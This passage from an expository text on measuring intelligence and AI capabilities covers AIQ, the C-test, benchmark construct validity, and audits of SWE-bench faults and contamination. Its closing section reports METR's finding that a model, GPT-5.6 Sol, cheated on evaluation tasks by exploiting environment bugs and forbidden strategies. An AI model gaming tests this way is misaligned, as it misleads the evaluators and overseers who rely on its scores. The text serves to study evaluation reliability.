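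These proofs show that the formula is incomplete until somebody chooses a machine, and that mathematics alone has not settled the choice. Their machines are contrived, however, so they don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank agents in opposite orders. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine with built-in list operations favours agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules favours agents that are good at logic. The choice of machine therefore affects which abilities the measure rewards, much as the choice of items does in an IQ test.

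Some pairs of agents may have no order until someone chooses how to weight the environments. Agent A, for example, does better in one environment and agent B in the other. Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that comparison is more fundamental than measurement, and that even comparison may be impossible for some pairs.

### Estimating Υ

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every string. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits could do so. With a short addition, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But then a program of little more than 1,000 bits would print a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. We can still find a short program for a string, which shows that the string's complexity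 is no higher than that program's length.

Legg and Veness avoided calculating K by choosing programs at random. If you pick each bit of a program by tossing a coin, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Short programs therefore come up more often, which gives simple environments more weight. They estimated an agent's intelligence as its average reward over the sampled programs and called this estimate the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ.

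"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (Legg and Veness, 2011) uses BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine, and adds a ninth symbol that produces random output. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward flipped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

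In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent did worst, and an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action did slightly better. Above them were three versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, did best, though it did less well in shorter trials because it learned slowly. Changing the number of symbols a memory cell could hold made no important difference to the results.

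This is some evidence that AIQ measures what it should, but all the agents were learning programs of similar kinds, and Legg and Veness tried only one machine. Pereyda and Holder (2025) object in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* that random sampling rarely produces a complex environment. Legg and Veness found that a substantial share of their programs had 20 symbols or more, and that many programs of about 30 symbols produced environments that seemed incomprehensible to them. But those environments may not resemble anything an agent would meet outside the test.

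### Levin complexity and the C-test

The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a complexity that we can calculate, at least in principle, because it also counts running time:

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it runs. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) is 20 + 10 = 30. If no other program that produces the same output has a lower sum, the output has Kt = 30. A 26-bit program that produced the same output in four steps would lower Kt to 26 + 2 = 28.

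With K, a short program may run forever, and we can't always tell whether it will stop. With Kt, once we have found a program with a value of 30, we need to check only the shorter or faster ones, each for a limited number of steps. Kt also indicates how long a search might take. Hernández-Orallo explains that a systematic search through all programs, giving shorter ones more time, would find a program with a value of 30 within about 2³⁰ steps. Each additional unit of Kt doubles that limit.

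In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used Levin complexity to build the C-test, which consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. The difficulty of an item depends on how short and fast a program that produces the series can be, not on how many people solve it. For example, the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one going forwards in steps of two (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

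The test makers also required that no other program of about the same length produce a different continuation of an item. The series a, b, b, c, c doesn't meet this requirement. If the rule is "the nth letter n times", the next letter is c. If it is "one a, then every other letter twice", the next letter is d. The rules are about equally simple, so a solver who gives either answer has reasoned well. IQ tests often rely on the test maker's intuition to avoid such items. According to Legg and Hutter, the requirement also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

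The C-test presupposes that solvers know the order of the alphabet, and that continuing a pattern is a fair sample of intelligence. Legg and Hutter object that the solver only observes and never has to explore or act. Calculating the difficulties is also expensive, since a program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion candidates. (Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version uses language models as reference machines instead.)

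A formal scale of difficulty doesn't prevent a narrow program from succeeding either. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) thought that simple programs that did well on IQ tests, like the 960-line one, would also do well on the C-test, so they tried an interactive test.

### People against Q-learning

The test was a simplified version of one that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed in 2010, when they noted that having a definition of intelligence does not guarantee a way to evaluate it. A player moved between cells in environments of different sizes. The easiest had three cells and the largest had nine. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved in repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player had to work out which character was which and predict where Good would go.

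Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave the test to 20 people from a university department and to a Q-learning agent. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that no suggestive image, such as a skull, would reveal which agent was Evil. Each test had seven environments and 350 moves.

The people earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, on a scale from −1 to 1 where random play averages zero. The difference was not statistically significant, so the total score did not distinguish the people from Q-learning, an algorithm that the team did not consider very intelligent. The measure of complexity predicted difficulty to some extent, since both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, with a correlation of −.26 for people and −.44 for Q-learning.

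Some of this was due to the design. The team had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best one for environments of this type. With only 20 people, the test could also have missed a real difference. But the team thought the main fault was the preference for simple environments, which left little room for rich interaction, dealing with others or building on earlier knowledge. This fault is called construct underrepresentation. Legg and Veness also suggested that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

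The team judged the test against their prior belief that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. That is hard to avoid, but it brings human judgment back into a measure meant to do without it. A defender of the measure could instead accept the result. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. But no formal measure of intelligence has a record like that of the thermometer, which people came to trust over touch. When a measure of intelligence contradicts such a strong belief, it is therefore reasonable to doubt the measure first.

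### Search efficiency in organisms

Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin (no relation to Levin complexity) proposed a measure for living things in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025). They treat an organism as searching through possible states for one that solves its problem, and compare it with a search that proceeds at random:

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of random search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

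If an amoeba reaches a food source in 100 steps and a random walk would take 10,000, its search efficiency is 2. A value of 0 means that it does no better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin applied the measure to amoebae moving towards a chemical signal and to planarians, flatworms that lose their heads in a barium chloride solution and then grow new ones that tolerate barium. The measure doesn't require either organism to follow instructions or respond to an examiner's rewards.

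The examiner still has to decide what the organism's problem is, which states it could have tried and how much effort each step takes. These choices can greatly affect the score. If the examiner assumes that a flatworm had to switch ten more genes correctly on or off, the random search takes about 1,000 times as much effort, and the flatworm's score rises by 3 although it did nothing different. Comparing a flatworm's score with an amoeba's therefore assumes that the examiner described both problems in equal detail.

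A high score also doesn't show that the organism worked out the solution itself, because evolution may have supplied it. Wang distinguishes a system's current ability to solve problems from the rate at which that ability grows with experience, and regards only the rate as intelligence. By his standard, a system that improves from 20 to 60 points in a month is more intelligent than one that stays at 80. This comparison assumes that the scores form an interval scale.

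### Complexity and similarity of tests

Pereyda and Holder start from existing tests instead of random programs. They object to benchmarks that simply average their parts. If a benchmark has two nearly identical arithmetic tests and one navigation test, the average counts arithmetic twice.

Their measure, which they also call AIQ, places each test in a space. More complex tests lie further from the origin, and tests with less in common lie further apart. The tests mark out a shape, which shrinks according to how far a system's results fall short. The remaining volume is the system's AIQ. A second arithmetic test adds little to the volume because it lies very close to the first. The volume can also fall faster than an average score would. If a three-dimensional shape shrinks evenly to half its width, only an eighth of its volume is left.

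They define the complexity of a test by taking the smallest system that can reach each level of performance and adding up the lengths of those systems' shortest descriptions. Nobody can calculate this exactly either, so they estimate it using chosen baseline systems. They warn that a badly chosen baseline can make the estimate highly inaccurate. The estimate therefore depends on the baseline much as Υ depends on the reference machine.

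The measure also assumes that intelligence has a limited number of separate dimensions. Pereyda and Holder cite research on human abilities that found eight to ten broad categories, and possibly as many as 20, but machine abilities may not divide up the same way.

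## Whether AI benchmarks measure the abilities they name

Developers announce new AI models with benchmark scores rather than values of Υ. Recent announcements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have included results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Customers, regulators and journalists also rely on these scores. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, complain that a limited technical result then becomes public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety".

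### From correct answers to an ability

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the GSM8K word problems and its developer concludes that it can reason. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide conclusions of this kind into smaller inferences:

- Generalization goes from the problems in the test to new ones from the same source, under the sampling conditions given in the first section.
- Extrapolation goes on to other sets of word problems. The model must still do well when the problems come from elsewhere or when somebody scores them differently.
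- Conceptualization goes from all these tests to reasoning itself. The task must capture what is essential to reasoning, the items must cover its main varieties, and the score must reflect success at it.

If any of these fails, the developer's conclusion lacks support, however strong the others are.

Conceptualization also needs a definition. Branford and Kraft give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know whether a model will calculate accurately in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it does mathematics as people do. One test is unlikely to answer both questions.

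Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term such as "reasoning", and the systematized concept is the definition researchers settle on. The other two are the measurement instrument, such as a benchmark, and the measurements themselves. They observe that machine learning researchers seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

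*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) takes these levels from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, and describes validity problems as mismatches between them. For example, if a definition of reasoning requires valid steps but the scorer checks only the final number, a model can get full marks for an invalid argument that reaches the right answer.

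Even a simple task can have an unsuitable scoring rule. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the leading test of image recognition in the 2010s. Each photograph has one official label, and a program succeeds if any of its five guesses matches that label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as a success for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, although four of the guesses are absurd. A program that names three other breeds of dog and two objects in the background fails.

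### The case against general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues took the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold categories such as tall things and things that can tickle you. The last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

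Raji and colleagues criticised the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general AI. Their main examples were ImageNet and GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. They argued that any such collection is specific and limited, so a high score on it cannot establish a general ability. ImageNet's 1,000 categories, for example, include 90 breeds of dog, which the organisers added to make the task harder. This gives an advantage to programs that are good at telling dogs apart, although a definition of vision would give no reason to favour that skill.

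Adding more items doesn't solve this. To sample fairly from "everything a person can see" or "all uses of language", researchers would need a list of what belongs in each and in what proportions. Raji and colleagues therefore wanted benchmarks to cover specific, well-described tasks, and recommended other methods, such as audits and targeted test suites, for exploring what a system can do.

One could object that nobody drew the items of an IQ test from a complete list of mental tasks either. Psychologists defend these tests partly by showing that quite different selections of tasks rank people similarly. If different selections also ranked AI systems similarly, an arbitrary selection would do less harm. Finding out requires comparing scores, so the argument against general benchmarks cannot settle the matter alone.

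### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully researchers design benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

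One expert answered a questionnaire about each paper, covering the definition of the phenomenon, the choice of tasks, the scoring and the claims. To check these answers, pairs of experts read a random 46 of the papers. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging .524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
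|---|---|
| No definition of the phenomenon | 21.8% |
| A contested definition | about 37% |
| Convenience samples only | 12.3% |
| Convenience samples combined with other methods | 27.0% |
| Random sampling, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Definitions appeared in 78.2 percent of the papers, and 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. About 59 percent of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none.

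A convenience sample consists of items that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

The lack of statistics makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. If a model gets 80 percent on 200 independently sampled items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 74.5 to 85.5 percent. If another model scored 83 percent on a similar test, that would be weak evidence that it is better.

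Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon they want to measure and test its parts separately, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose a representative sample of tasks. They should also explain the limits of any data they reuse, check for contamination, report uncertainty, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

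GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and its makers attribute their difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands. The problems also require arithmetic, so a model may understand a problem but multiply incorrectly. They therefore propose letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 37, which the scoring program then evaluates. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but find its connection to logical reasoning less clear.

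The review covers what benchmark developers did and reported, which doesn't establish whether their benchmarks work. A benchmark may measure reasoning well without a published definition, and a careful definition doesn't guarantee that it measures reasoning rather than something else. Branford and Kraft go too far when they cite the review and conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack construct validity or evidence for it. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which may be influential.

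### Several concepts, several methods

Researchers can use Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, introduced earlier for psychological tests, to check whether benchmark scores mainly reflect the concept being tested or the format of the test. Suppose they test both reasoning and knowledge, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with free answers, which gives four sets of scores. The made-up correlations below show what they might find in each case.

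| Pair of tests | Concept matters most | Format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (free answers) | .70 | .30 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (multiple choice) | .40 | .75 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (free answers) | .30 | .25 |

The first column of numbers shows convergent and discriminant validity. In the second column, scores on the reasoning test agree much more with scores on a knowledge test in the same format than with scores on another reasoning test.

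Existing AI benchmarks don't form such a neat design, because different teams made them for different purposes. There is also no reasoning benchmark that everyone accepts as valid and could use as a standard for the others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. They labelled each one with a concept, based on what its makers said it measured or on an existing classification. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. Another 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests.

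The team gave these 56 benchmarks to 53 models with up to 685 billion parameters, using at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones and four on which scores depended on following an output format, leaving 48. The instructions for one of those last four required a single word, but 52 items had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those items.

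### Knowledge and reasoning

Desai and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same capability label tended to agree, but except in summarization, they agreed no more than benchmarks with different labels did. On average, two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did.

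Two benchmarks may rank models alike even though the models succeed on different kinds of items, so the team also looked at individual answers. They used two versions of the one-parameter item response model from the first section. One gave each AI model a single ability θ for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other gave it a separate θ for each benchmark. The team hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better.

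The AUC measures the quality of the predictions as the chance that the statistical model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Using two abilities instead of one raised the AUC by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for pairs with one of each. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved predictions less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

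Desai and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts. Their conclusion applies to the way they ran the tests, which gave models little room to reason in writing. On most multiple-choice benchmarks, they told models to answer with only a letter and normally limited the answer to five tokens (words or pieces of words). GSM8K was an exception, since models could write out a short solution. Many models need to write out intermediate steps, so requiring short answers may have made the reasoning benchmarks depend more on what a model already knew. Repeating the study with room for written reasoning would test this.

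The scoring method may also explain why summarization appears distinct. Both summarization benchmarks use a score that counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary, and none of the other capability benchmarks do.

### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues ran a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to estimate how strongly a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers compared with a correct answer, and free answers graded by a language model. Shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

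This evidence is weaker than it appears because format and concept overlap so much in these data. Language models graded only refusal benchmarks, and they graded all but one of those. The exception, a multiple-choice test from the SG-Bench collection, ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks. But choosing between two options is also a different task from declining a harmful request, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of format.

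A comparison of bias benchmarks comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, since several of them give separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree better than one benchmark's scores for gender and race. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher within the same benchmark than across benchmarks. The meaning of a model's "gender bias" score evidently depends a great deal on which benchmark produced it.

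### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a question-answering benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that the question cannot be answered. A model may answer "John" because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

BBQ has both a bias score and an accuracy score, and developers usually report accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was higher by 0.15 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An improvement in accuracy could therefore reflect better reasoning with no change in how a model treats different groups. According to their survey of model announcements, BBQ accuracy was the only result from the bias benchmarks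 in their study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They found something similar for DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, given facts such as age, race and education. Larger differences between groups in these predictions produce a worse fairness score, so a model that knows more about actual inequality may score worse. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to rank lower on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this relation was stronger than the one between DecodingTrust-Fair and other bias benchmarks.

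These comparisons are a weak test, however, because the bias benchmarks agreed so little with one another. A benchmark can be closer to reasoning than to the other bias benchmarks without measuring reasoning well. The case against BBQ accuracy is convincing mainly because its items suggest why reasoning should affect the score. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had also linked BBQ accuracy to reasoning in an earlier statistical analysis.

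### Concepts with several parts and the effect of size

Many safety benchmarks with the same label agreed only weakly, and some even gave opposing rankings. This doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues draw a comparison with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. A baby can score low on one sign without scoring low on another. "Bias" may likewise cover several kinds of behaviour that have little to do with each other. Each benchmark may then measure one kind well, but calling its result a model's "bias" would still be misleading.

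Strong agreement between benchmarks is also ambiguous. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, larger or better-trained models may both know more and reason better, which would make knowledge and reasoning seem inseparable across a wide range of models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for a dominant general ability, which could produce this pattern.

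A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. It estimates how two quantities x and y are related among cases with the same value of a third quantity z:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)) ÷ √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose knowledge and reasoning scores correlate .85 with each other and .90 each with model size. The partial correlation between knowledge and reasoning, controlling for size, is then (.85 − .90 × .90) / (1 − .90²) = .04 / .19, or about .21. Among models of equal size, knowledge scores would predict reasoning scores only weakly, even though the original correlation of .85 made the two look almost the same.

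Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found evidence that size does have such an effect. He analysed scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. The statistical methods that psychologists use to find abilities behind test scores produced one dominant factor that seemed to stand for model size. That factor disappeared in his own model, which treats size as a cause of the abilities and the abilities as causes of the scores. Desai and colleagues suggest a statistical adjustment of this kind for future work, and it might separate knowledge from reasoning in their data. Developers of closed models such as GPT-5 do not publish the models' sizes, so researchers would have to estimate them or use another measure of general ability.

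The age of the models explains less. When Desai and colleagues analysed models released before October 2024 separately from later ones, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The contrast between format and concept was larger among the newer models. However, their sample includes few of the strongest models of 2026.

### Ranking and prediction without a construct

Someone who only needs to choose between two models may not care what a benchmark measures, as long as the better model scores higher. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes interpreting a score as a measure of a capability from using it to predict how a model will behave in practice.

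There is good evidence that ImageNet ranks models reliably. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers built a new test set in 2019 using the original method. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new photographs, but their order stayed the same. Another team tested 16 models trained on ImageNet on other image-classification tasks, and the order was again almost unchanged. The ImageNet ranking is therefore a good guide to which model will do better on other photographs, although a model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor estimate of how often it will misclassify them. That was enough to make ImageNet useful for tracking progress in image recognition, even though many of its categories are dog breeds and models are allowed five guesses per photograph.

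This defence means giving up the claim that a model can reason, and it requires evidence for each new use. ImageNet's rankings carried over to other sets of photographs, but that doesn't show that a ranking on mathematics problems carries over to legal advice. A ranking also doesn't show that the best model is good enough. A hospital that wants to use a model to read scans needs to know how often the model will be wrong, which a ranking doesn't measure.

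Prediction is also difficult when there is no past performance to check against. Kearns points out that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file taxes, price insurance or teach children, not how it does on a particular benchmark. Developers can test the system on last year's tax returns, but tax rules change. To judge whether the result will hold under new rules, they need some idea why the system succeeded. A system that learned to apply written rules should cope with new ones, but one that learned the usual answers for common cases may not. A well-supported claim about a construct can therefore help predict performance on cases that nobody has tested.

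## How a benchmark score can misstate an ability

Even if researchers agree on what coding ability is and choose tasks that require it, a model's score can still be too high or too low. The checks on its answers may be faulty, the model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find a way to pass without doing the task.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023. Its problems are change requests that programmers have already carried out in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the request and the code from before the change, and has to write the change itself. It passes if its code passes two sets of hidden automatic tests, one to check that the change works and the other to check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench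 Verified.

### Tests that reject correct answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

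In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not specify. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

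Faults like these lower the score. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the 500. If no correct solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, not far above the best model's 80.9. This limit is approximate, because some of the 82 were extremely difficult rather than impossible, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. We can't apply the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model tended to fail, where faulty tests are most likely.

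OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

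Some faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores, because the tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. About another quarter of the benchmark was broken in other ways. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reported a similar figure, with 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable as written. OpenAI's estimate may be too low, because its engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

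If a quarter of the tasks reject correct solutions, a score of 80.3 percent is hard to explain by coding ability alone. The best model must have passed some of the tasks that the auditors considered broken, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or because it already knew them.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, raises scores. OpenAI first suspected it in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required an option that the description did not mention, but the model's written reasoning referred to that option and the approximate software version that introduced it.

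Faulty tests and contamination can together put models in the wrong order. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken. Model A solves 80 percent of the sound tasks and scores 64. Model B solves 75 percent of them, for 60 points, and gains ten more by reproducing the original solutions to ten of the broken tasks from its training data. B scores 70 and appears to be better at programming.

A developer can look for contamination by comparing the training data with the test. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. A search for identical passages alone misses paraphrased test items and may miss items from datasets derived from the benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research.

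Outsiders usually can't compare a benchmark with a model's training data. Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) that most developers publish no figures on overlap and don't give others access to the training data. But outsiders can test what a model remembers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much of the information in their answers had not come from the questions. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks.

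Such a match is strong evidence that a model has seen the item, since it is very unlikely to reproduce a programmer's comment word for word by chance. But a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, so finding no match is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the item. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

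A developer can also overfit a test without training on its items, by using the same questions repeatedly, a practice *BAITBENCH* mentions. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on the same 200 items, and each version would solve 80 percent of all such problems. The standard error is about 2.8 points, as in the previous section's example. If the versions' random errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 84 percent on average, and the developer may publish that figure.

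### Prompts, tools and providers

The way testers run a model can raise or lower its score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model scored between 74 and 80 percent depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed even more.

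Several companies may offer the same openly available model over the internet. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored about 80 percent with some providers and less than 40 percent with others. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and some passed on the tester's settings incorrectly. Faults like these mostly lower scores, while a harness tailored to a benchmark can raise them. Testers can find both problems by changing one setting at a time and reading the failed attempts.

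Testers also have to decide what to do with items that fail to run. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 334 of the 477, it scores 70 percent, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

### Cheating and the time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model itself can keep working.

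METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures, which we can write as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of four hours and k = 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 25 percent chance on a twelve-hour task. For k = 1, this is the one-parameter item response model with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. The difficulties come from human working times instead of the models' answers.

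To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When so few tasks are hard enough to be informative, the estimate depends heavily on how METR scores each one.

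In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
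|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice and tries to cheat four times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

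METR normally counts cheating as failure. This shows what a model achieves by permitted means, but it underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly and didn't. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating overstates a model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

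METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Even the lowest estimate may be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR could read the model's written reasoning, which most outsiders can't. METR thinks that how often a model cheats depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

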